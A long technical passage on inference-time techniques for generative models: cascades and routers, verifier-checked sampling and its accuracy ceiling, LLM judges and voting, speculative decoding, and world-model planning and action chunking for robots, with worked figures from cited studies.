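Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade of two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems. GPT-6 Luna answered each problem first, a second Luna call rated its confidence in the answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was too low. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right and Sol alone got 97.88%, a difference of about one problem, but Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much. That ratio would have been 2.70 if the cost of the confidence ratings had been left out. The problems passed to Sol were harder than the rest, so it got only 94.12% of them right.

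This result comes from one pair of models on one set of problems that are fairly easy for both, so it may not apply to support tickets. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a smaller saving on mathematics problems. Its system uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model will succeed before it produces an answer. The system matched the 91.2% accuracy of a stronger model at 17% lower cost.

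*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports a broader test with eight models and five benchmarks. At the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the others. One reason is that when a model has low confidence, the question is often hard for every model, so further calls add cost and also give wrong answers.

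Routers have less information because they see only the request. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Many had almost the same accuracy, and the best were 10 to 30 points below an ideal router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The researchers suspect that routers mostly learn which models are best overall rather than which model suits a particular question. For eight of the methods, ten times as much training data, together with larger or retrained text encoders, added only 1.24 points on average. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

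High average accuracy can also hide a serious failure. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but gets every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong. The help desk could face the same problem with reports of stolen passwords. It can add a fixed rule that sends these tickets straight to the stronger model or to a person, and it can measure accuracy separately for each type of ticket and each language.

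### How much to leave to ordinary code

O'Neill argues for a strict division of labour. A database holds the records, ordinary code decides what happens next, and a separate layer of code handles all communication with the model and validates its output. The model does only the work that requires interpreting language. O'Neill warns in particular against using a long conversation as a record. A variable set to 5 in a program stays 5 until an instruction changes it, but a model with "x = 5" in its context may later produce a different value without any error message.

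At the help desk, the model can judge from a message that the tills have stopped working. Code should look up the customer's contract, add the guaranteed four hours to the time the message arrived, and check who may approve a refund. If the model proposes a refund, the program can treat the proposal like a request a customer typed into a web form, checking the amount and the permissions before carrying it out or refusing it with an explanation. Developers already know how to build such checks, which work the same way with any model.

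Even with this division, the model still has some influence over what happens next. O'Neill advises against using models for conditional routing, yet sorting tickets is a routing decision that depends on understanding prose. Code can make sure that the label is valid and that the ticket reaches the matching queue, but if the model chose the wrong label, that queue will be the wrong one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns about the opposite mistake of keeping workarounds that newer models no longer need. *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the software clear the context periodically. Anthropic says the assumption behind this fix no longer held for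 Claude Opus 4.5. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to consider what they can remove as models improve. Anthropic sells these models and benefits when customers give them more work, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

A rigid wrapper can also discard useful information. If a model's output is restricted to three labels, it cannot show that a message is spam or that it describes two separate problems. Adding a field for "needs a person" would fix this. The MeMoDecode study offers some support for relying on stronger models, since GPT-5.5 answered 82.2% of the CLEVR questions correctly without constraints, compared with 65.7% for the best constrained model. But 17% of GPT-5.5's programs still contained a rule violation that a solver could have caught.

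The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different code. Clearing the context, splitting a task into tiny steps and correcting a model's most common formatting mistake all compensate for weaknesses that a better model may not have. The help desk can test whether each one is still needed by running last month's tickets with and without it. A better model would still need code that looks up contract terms and checks refund permissions, because the terms are in the company's records and skill at reading tickets doesn't give a model the authority to spend the company's money.

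## How much is gained by generating many candidates and checking them?

The help-desk program calls the model again only when an answer fails validation. A system can instead generate many candidates from the start and use a verifier to choose which one to return. For example, a software company might have a model write ten possible fixes for a bug, run its tests on each, and submit one that passes. The company pays for ten model calls instead of one, and the gain depends on both the tests and the model.

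### Coverage

If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the probability that at least one is correct:

C = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, coverage is 30% for one candidate, 66% for three and 97% for ten.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, including SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. These models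 and prices are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if it gets more attempts and something can pick out the good ones.

The 56% measures coverage, because the same tests both selected the fixes and graded them. Some of those tests come from the developers' eventual repair of the bug. A company with a new bug doesn't have such tests yet, so it should expect a lower success rate.

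In the same study, generating more candidates helped little when no tests existed to identify a correct one. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a coverage of 82.9% with 100 candidates and 98.44% with 10,000. But the system still had to choose one answer, and over the same range the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems solved. One of the methods was majority voting, which returns the most common answer. If the correct answer appears in 1% of candidates and a particular wrong answer in 20%, generating more candidates only makes majority voting more certain to return a wrong answer.

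The rare correct answers usually came from valid reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found more than 90% of it valid. A better verifier would therefore have had valid reasoning to detect.

### The success formula

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses two properties of the verifier to derive the probability that the returned answer is correct. The true-accept rate t is the share of correct candidates the verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

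A candidate is correct and passes the verifier with probability a = tp. It is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts any one candidate with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to return with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever accepted candidate it returns is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

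S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This is a ceiling that no number of additional candidates can raise.

Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones. Of all candidates, 27% are correct and accepted, and 7% are incorrect and accepted. The success rate therefore can't exceed 0.27/0.34, or 79%, however many candidates are generated. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is correct is 97%, and the chance that the system returns a correct one is 78%. On a harder task where each candidate has a 5% chance of being correct, the same verifier accepts 14% of candidates, but only 4.5% of all candidates are both correct and accepted, so the ceiling falls to 32%.

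| Candidates | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 40% | 25% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 79% | 92% | 32% |

The ceiling falls because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1 on the harder task. Out of 20 candidates, the verifier accepts an average of 0.9 correct and 1.9 wrong. Reducing f from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling from 32% to 83%, while increasing t from 0.9 to 1 would raise it only to 34%. A company with a limited budget for improving its tests should therefore spend it on catching more wrong fixes.

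With a single candidate, the verifier reduces success from 30% to 27%, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and has no other to return. Iyengar found a larger drop with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. When the agent made one attempt per issue, checking its fixes with a language model reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

But in these figures, a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. In the example with p = 0.3, the unchecked system returns a wrong answer 70% of the time and the checked one 7% of the time. For a company that installs fixes automatically, that reduction could easily justify a success rate three percentage points lower. On hard tasks, however, extra candidates make wrong answers more common. With p = 0.05, the system returns a wrong answer 9.5% of the time with one candidate, 53% with ten and 68% with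 fifty.

### Hard tasks and shared blind spots

The formula applies to one task at a time, and p varies between tasks. On some tasks, almost every candidate fails. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten candidates would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculated 61% from the success rates on individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

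Adding a second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the candidates between the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Software agents also tend to fail on the same problems. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

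A company can't look up its values of p, t and f, so the paper proposes estimating them from a pilot. The company generates perhaps 8 to 64 candidates for each task in a set with known answers and records which ones the verifier accepts. The paper's method, SPLIT, then uses the formula to choose the models, the number of candidates and the amount of checking for a given budget. On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

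Part of that advantage comes from budgets too small for even one call to the strongest model. The rule "use the strongest model" returned nothing in those cases, which lost it about 12 points on MATH. A company would notice this failure without a formula. On programming problems with real tests, SPLIT beat the same rule by only 0.32 points, which was not statistically significant.

The formula also implies that a system can stop at the first accepted candidate, because later ones are no more likely to be correct. In simulations on programming problems, stopping early had about the same success rate and cost 5% to 25% less. However, generating candidates one after another may be much slower than generating ten at once.

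Iyengar reports several limits. The formula assumes that candidates are independent for a given task, so it does not account for a model that writes almost the same wrong fix ten times. The pilot must also resemble later use. When it contained only the oldest software agents, forecasts for newer agents were far too low. For predicting coverage alone, a simple curve fitted to the pilot was slightly more accurate. The paper reused published outputs, many of them from models released in 2024, so its percentages may not hold for current models, although the algebra does not depend on the model's age.

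### Proof checkers and unit tests

Verifiers differ most in how many wrong answers they accept. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Its false-accept rate is effectively zero, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. If it sometimes runs out of time on correct proofs, the system only has to generate more candidates. Someone still has to translate the problem into the checker's formal language, and a valid proof of a badly translated statement is of little use. Most business tasks, including bug reports, have no such formal version.

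Unit tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so they can miss errors on any other input. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a version that converted decimals to whole numbers, which passed the tests because they contained only whole numbers.

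Their study showed that imperfect tests limit how much repeated attempts can gain, before Iyengar derived the general formula for that limit. It checked candidate programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and used much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was right more often than the weak models' accepted programs were.

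Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, and assumed that generating programs was free. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. For the Code Llama models, accepted programs became less reliable only slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts could be worthwhile when the penalty was small.

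Although the model itself does not get worse, later attempts are less reliable because the tasks still without an accepted answer are mostly hard ones. For the two tasks in the table above, 98% of tasks with p = 0.3 have an accepted answer after ten candidates, compared with 78% of tasks with p = 0.05. On the harder tasks, 68% of accepted answers are wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at build time, when a verifier was used to select mathematical solutions as training data. Human experts reviewed a sample of accepted solutions and judged 28% of them wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. A system can therefore treat the number of failed attempts as a warning. The software company could accept a fix that passes early and have a developer check one that passes only on the eighth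 attempt.

A stronger generator can also raise the verifier's false-accept rate, f, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar calculated f on HumanEval for 17 models and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues, but that study measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

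A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often even though a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Let p be the chance that a program is correct and f the chance that a wrong program passes, and suppose the tests accept every correct program. In 100 attempts, a weak model with p = 0.3 and f = 0.02 produces on average 30 correct and 1.4 wrong accepted programs, so 4.5% of its accepted programs are wrong. A strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 produces 90 correct and 3 wrong ones, so 3.2% are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs pass 15 times as often, but it writes only a seventh as many. A company that changes its model has to measure f again, because the old value may be much too low.

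Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming-contest problems and found that for 35 problems, at least one solution failed the official tests. Often the problem allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of issues had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail the same fix on another. Running each test several times would reveal many of these inconsistent tests before the system relies on them.

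### Scoring models and judges

When no test can run, a system can use another model as the verifier. This model, often called a reward model, scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Some robots choose between sampled movements similarly, by scoring the future that a world model predicts for each.

When a system picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, its accuracy is limited by how often the top-scoring answers are correct, so a few wrong answers with excellent scores can lower it a lot. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, a published method that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language models judged each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, below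 the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge, which a company could not have predicted from the mathematics result alone.

A judge returns a verdict instead of a number. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 judges and scoring models on 200 solutions that leading models of that year wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions as correct or incorrect. The main measure combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. Accepting every step scores 0, and guessing at random with even odds scores 50.

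GPT-5 scored 86 on individual steps, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 18. The weak judges failed because they accepted almost every step. In the success formula, t and f are then both close to 1, so a/s is close to p and checking is barely better than picking a candidate at random. One open-weight judge accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result after proving it for a single input. Scoring models did no better. A large one trained to check mathematical steps scored 37 when asked to find the first error in each solution, which is worse than a coin flip.

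Newer judges are probably better at these problems, but newer generators also make errors that are harder to find. In the same study, all three judges examined in detail caught mistakes most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. Using another model to check the results is also a poor way to measure a verifier's errors. When Rao and colleagues gave their accepted solutions to human experts and two language models, one model flagged roughly half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter.

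### More votes or longer checks

Taking a majority vote among several judges, or among repeated verdicts from one judge, reduces errors if the mistakes are independent. In the data Iyengar used for MATH-500, however, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote would accept them too.

The paper gives an exact condition for when voting lowers the ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the ceiling if

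Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the paper's example, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive. A single call accepts these 75% of the time and the other wrong answers only 5% of the time, so it accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A vote among very many calls accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others, so F rises to 60%. If judges always accept the same 90% of correct answers and always reject the rest, voting leaves T at 90%. With p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

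On MATH-500, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The condition therefore held for the data as a whole, but success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. This gain does not account for the extra calls. When each judge call was counted as equal to generating one candidate, always using nine calls did worse than always using one on both sets of questions.

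In tests by Pandit and colleagues, longer reasoning improved proof checking more than majority voting did. They ran an open-weight judge, gpt-oss-20B, at different reasoning settings, which control how much text it generates before its verdict. Its score rose from 60 at the lowest setting to 71 at the highest, while majority votes among 4 to 16 runs at the lowest setting did not meaningfully improve on one run. The score of the larger gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 with longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that many short checks miss the same errors because checking a proof is sequential, with each step depending on those before it, but they did not test this explanation.

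A judge can also do better if the system gives it a narrower question. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divide the check into two jobs:

- A model looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it.
- A model examines each proposed error separately, usually 16 times, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution invalid.

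The system rejects the solution if any one error is judged serious in enough of its 16 verdicts. The method is intended for research problems where correct solutions are rare and an expert reads everything that passes. Its designers therefore capped the share of correct solutions it could reject, for example at 5%, and measured how many wrong solutions it could remove within that limit.

| Wrong solutions rejected by gpt-oss-120B at a 5% limit on false rejections | Majority voting | Errors proposed, then checked |
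|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Additional votes on whole solutions soon stopped helping, because they gave a more exact estimate of how often the judge would reject a solution, but the judge rejected some wrong solutions no more often than correct ones. The two-part check uses many more calls per solution, but it still rejected more wrong solutions when Nie and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens on the research problems.

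The improvement reduces an expert's workload, but much of the work remains. If 5% of solutions are correct, an expert relying on the voting result for research problems would read about 13.8 solutions for each correct one. With the two-part check, this falls to about 9.4. By the same figures, at most 7% of solutions that pass voting and 11% of those that pass the two-part check are correct, so a system that returned a passing solution without expert review would usually be wrong.

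The comparison is somewhat favourable to both methods, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on. A company would have to choose its threshold using earlier cases and could end up rejecting more than 5% of correct answers. The researchers also deliberately used relatively weak judges to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With stronger models, they applied the method to 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections.

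### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also generates candidates and checks them, but its check is exact. A large language model normally needs one pass through all its parameters for each token it generates. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass that takes about as long as generating one token.

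For this calculation, let q(x) be the probability that the small model assigns to a token x, and p(x) the probability that the large model assigns to it. The program proceeds as follows:

1. The small model draws a token x from q.
2. The program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, meaning that it sets negative differences to zero and divides the rest by their sum.

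After a rejection, the program discards any later guesses, because they followed a token that is no longer there.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The large model's probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.4) and the small model's are q = (0.8, 0.2). The small model proposes A 80% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the probability of outputting A. The small model proposes B 20% of the time, and the program always accepts it because p is larger than q for B, which contributes 0.2 to the probability of outputting B.

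The remaining 0.2 of the probability comes from rejected proposals of A. Since p − q is −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, the replacement is always B, which brings B's total to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The output therefore follows (0.6, 0.4), the same distribution as if the large model had drawn the token itself.

This works for any number of tokens. Accepted guesses contribute q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) to the probability of outputting token x, which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Where p(x) is larger, replacements contribute the remaining p(x) − q(x). The total is therefore always p(x), however bad the small model is.

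A bad small model only reduces the speed. At the example's acceptance rate of 80%, with four guesses at a time, one pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the program draws using the large model's probabilities at the end. At 30%, the average is 1.4, and the time spent running the small model may cancel the gain.

The check in speculative decoding is exact because it compares two sets of probabilities that the program can read directly. It does not test whether the text is true, so a large model that would misread an invoice's due date 5% of the time will do so just as often with speculative decoding.

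## How do robots use generative models while they act?

A robot can use a generative model to predict what a movement will do, to generate the movement, or both. In each case, the model has to keep up with the physical world. If a cup is sliding off a tray, the robot can't wait ten seconds for a better answer, as a help desk could.

### Training on predictions or planning with them

Before deployment, developers can train a robot's policy, the part that maps observations to actions, inside a world model. Dreamer, a series of systems that Danijar Hafner and colleagues started in 2019, works this way. Its world model generates imagined sequences of states, and the policy learns from them which actions earn a reward. Once deployed, the policy produces an action for each observation without searching through possible futures.

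A robot can also search for actions at runtime, which engineers call model predictive control. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each one leads, and the robot executes the first step of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans again. Searching at every decision takes more computation than using a trained policy, but a planner can accept a new goal without more training, while a trained policy may fail on goals unlike those in its training.

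### One planning cycle

Suppose an arm has to push a block to a mark on a table. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, describe a planner that compares 64 sequences of movements at a time. A conventional cycle of that size runs as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called a latent representation, and does the same for a picture of the block on the mark.
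2. The planner draws 64 sequences of 25 small arm movements from a probability distribution.
3. The world model predicts the latent representation of the scene at the end of each sequence.
4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, which is the squared distance between the predicted numbers and those of the goal picture.
5. The planner keeps the eight sequences with the lowest costs, calculates their average and spread, and draws 64 new sequences from a distribution with that average and spread.
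6. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot executes the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new picture and returns to step 1.

The repeated drawing, scoring and narrowing is called the cross-entropy method. Working with 192 numbers takes much less computation than generating a full picture for every sequence and comparing it with the goal.

The new picture in the last step lets the robot correct for the model's errors. If the model predicted that a push would move the block 2 cm, and friction stopped it after 1.5 cm, the next plan starts from the block's real position. But planning after every movement takes a lot of computation, so many systems carry out several movements before planning again. The simulated robots in Zhang and colleagues' tests carry out all 25 movements in a plan before they receive another picture.

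### Why search finds the model's errors

A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. A sequence may rank highly because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it will turn out, and the prediction alone doesn't show which.

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the best prediction, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5σ, so the chosen plan looks that much better than it is. If every plan would really leave the block 5 cm from the mark and σ is 1 cm, the predicted distance for the chosen plan is about 2.5 cm. A larger search makes the prediction for the chosen plan less trustworthy, because the average overestimate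 rises from about 1.5σ with ten plans to 3.2σ with 1,000.

Search can still be worthwhile if the plans differ in true quality. If true quality and the errors in estimating it both have standard deviation σ, the best-looking of 100 plans appears about 3.5σ better than average, and half of that advantage is real. If the errors are twice as large as the real differences, only a fifth of the apparent advantage is real.

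Real planners can do worse than this calculation suggests, because a world model's errors tend to cluster where it had little training data, and each round of the search moves closer to whatever scored well in the previous round. A model trained on few examples of a block hitting a wall might predict that the block passes through. The planner will then find and choose that route because it is the shortest. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such impossible shortcuts "wormholes" and describes planning as "fundamentally adversarial". The same problem limits systems that return the highest-scoring of many answers, but a robot acts on its choice before anyone reviews it.

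### Longer predictions

Errors also grow as a model predicts further ahead. A conventional world model predicts one step at a time and starts each step from its previous prediction, so earlier errors carry over into later steps. If each step adds 1 mm of error in the same direction, the prediction is 10 mm off after ten steps and 50 mm off after fifty.

Contact between objects often makes this worse. A finger that lands slightly to one side of a block's centre turns the block, and the next push then lands even further from the centre. Let e be the new error at each step and g the fraction by which existing error grows. After n steps the total is

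E = e × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

With e = 1 mm and g = 0.1, the error is 16 mm after ten steps and about 1.2 metres after fifty.

Replanning limits how much prediction error builds up because every new observation resets it, but it can't help if the first movement has already knocked the block off the table. A shorter horizon, meaning fewer predicted steps, also reduces the error. However, the planner may then push the block straight towards the goal and get it stuck behind a wall, because going round the wall would at first take the block further from the goal.

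Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of world models trained separately. The planner averages their predictions and can subtract a penalty where they disagree, which suggests that the training data were thin there. With five models whose errors are independent, averaging would reduce the overestimate for 100 plans from 2.5σ to about 1.1σ. But models trained on the same data often share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Using five models also requires five times as many predictions.

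### Planning in two levels

Hierarchical planning divides a long task into short ones. Zhou and colleagues' system, ID-WM, has two world models. The upper one is a diffusion model that receives the current state and a list of random numbers, and generates a state the robot could reach within 25 steps. From a given state, the same list always leads to the same result, so the planner can treat the list as an action. The planner searches for a sequence of five lists that ends near the goal, which gives it a chain of subgoals covering up to 125 steps.

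The lower model predicts the effects of individual actions. The planner uses it to find actions that reach each subgoal in turn, then makes a new chain of subgoals after working through the old one. Each search over individual actions only has to look a short way ahead, and the upper model has to make only five linked predictions for the whole chain.

The design also makes it harder for the planner to find wormholes. Typical random numbers produce states like those in the training data, whereas an unrestricted search might find any state that the model gets wrong. Numbers too far from zero can still produce impossible jumps, so the planner penalizes them.

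Zhou and colleagues tested ID-WM only in simulated environments. These included a maze, a room with a dividing wall and PushT, a common benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Averaged over six settings, ID-WM succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a policy that imitates recorded actions and 41% for a planner with a single world model. Four of the six settings were versions of PushT, where the single-model planner did worst. In the maze, it nearly matched ID-WM, at 97% against 99%.

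Planning with ID-WM had no advantage in success rate over the imitation policy in PushT when the goal was fixed, because both succeeded every time. When the goal was random and the training data had no added rotations or shifts, ID-WM's success rate fell to 77% and the imitation policy's to 21%.

In all of those tests, the planner received the exact positions of objects. Zhou and colleagues also tested planning from camera images in PushT. The comparison included DINO-WM, a single-level planner that also serves as ID-WM's lower level, and HWM, another hierarchical system.

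| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

Hierarchy helps on longer tasks, since ID-WM and DINO-WM share the same lower model. But the robot still fails three times out of four on arbitrary goals, even in simulation, so it is far from useful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that searching with a diffusion model takes longer than running a policy or an ordinary world model, because every candidate subgoal needs several rounds of noise removal.

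### Planning against a deadline

Fast-JEPA is designed to make planning faster. A small action model generates one complete plan aimed at the goal, and the system searches only among variations of that plan instead of starting from random movements. The world model also predicts the state at the end of each 25-movement sequence directly from the current observation, without predicting the states in between.

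The second change saves most of the predictions. Two rounds of 64 sequences and one final check make 129 sequences. A conventional world model predicts each sequence in five stages, so it needs 645 predictions. Fast-JEPA needs one per sequence, plus four to make the initial plan, for a total of 133. In the tests, direct prediction cut scoring time from 11.2 to 2.3 milliseconds, and the success rate stayed about the same.

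Zhang and colleagues compared their planner with others on four simulated tasks: PushT, a jointed arm reaching for a target, a gripper moving a cube, and an agent navigating between two rooms. LeWM combines a world model with a conventional search, and INTACT generates plans without searching.

| Simulated tests | LeWM | INTACT | Fast-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original tasks | 82.4% | 95.6% | 96.5% |
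| Success with deadlines | 12.3% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Success with moving goals or doorways | 1.8% | 56.3% | 73.8% |
| Planning time, original tasks | 730 ms | 26.2 ms | 10.9 ms |

In the original tasks, the environment doesn't change while the robot plans, so slow planning doesn't hurt its results. The deadline tests count planning time. The reaching task allows 1.2 seconds, and each movement takes 0.04 seconds. LeWM spends 0.76 seconds on its first plan, which leaves time for 11 movements. Fast-JEPA plans in 0.013 seconds, which leaves time for 29. With the deadline, LeWM's success rate on this task falls from 86% to 7%, while Fast-JEPA's falls from 96% to 87%.

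Fast-JEPA's lead over INTACT, however, probably comes from better plans. Speed doesn't explain it, because their planning times differ by only about 11 milliseconds, less than a single movement takes in any of the four tasks. The delay tests also point to better plans. When Zhang and colleagues delayed every planner equally, by up to 800 milliseconds, Fast-JEPA still led at every delay on three of the four tasks. But its success rate fell sharply with longer delays on the reaching and cube tasks, so a robot whose camera or network adds half a second would lose much of the benefit of a fast planner.

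Most of Fast-JEPA's success comes from the initial plan. When the simulated robot carried out that plan unchanged, it succeeded 93.8% of the time, and searching for variations raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Without the initial plan, the same amount of search succeeded only 68.2% of the time. On the cube task, the initial plan succeeded in every trial without search.

These are favourable conditions for a planner. On the original tasks, the goal was a state that a recorded demonstration had reached 25 steps later, and the computer had a powerful workstation processor. Zhang and colleagues designed the deadline and changed-condition tests themselves and didn't test a physical robot. The changed conditions involved moving targets and doorways, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the planner works with unfamiliar objects or lighting.

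### Generating actions directly

Many robots use a generative model to produce actions directly, without a search. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of movements the way other diffusion models generate pictures, guided by the camera image. This suits tasks with several good solutions. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a diffusion policy samples one of the two routes, while a program that predicts the average movement steers into the obstacle.

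Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to produce actions. Given the instruction "put the red mug on the shelf", it can use what it learned about mugs and shelves from the web, but it still has to learn from robot data how to turn an instruction into a movement. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes this step as the point where such models have stalled.

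Both kinds of policy usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions from a single call. Suppose a robot carries out one action every 20 milliseconds and the model needs 200 milliseconds to compute a chunk. When the chunk arrives, the observation it is based on is already ten actions old. An arm moving at half a metre per second has travelled 10 cm in that time.

If the model returned one action per call, the robot would have no action to carry out in nine of every ten time slots. With a chunk of 32 actions, the robot can carry out stored actions while the model computes the next chunk. When the new chunk arrives, the program skips its first ten actions, whose time has passed, and starts at the eleventh. Even if the computer starts each computation as soon as the last one ends, every action the robot carries out is based on a picture that is 0.2 to 0.4 seconds old.

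Chunks also keep the movement consistent. A policy that samples a new action at every step might start to pass an obstacle on the left and then switch to the right. The model generates all the actions in a chunk together, so they follow one route.

A longer chunk requires fewer calls but leaves the robot moving for longer on old information. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the smaller version of the company's Cosmos 3 policy generates 32 actions per call on a computer that fits inside a robot, and that the robot carries out 15 actions a second. At that rate, a chunk lasts 2.1 seconds. If the robot carries out the whole chunk and a person moves the mug after half a second, the arm continues towards the old position for another 1.6 seconds unless a separate controller stops it.

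### Predicting images and actions together

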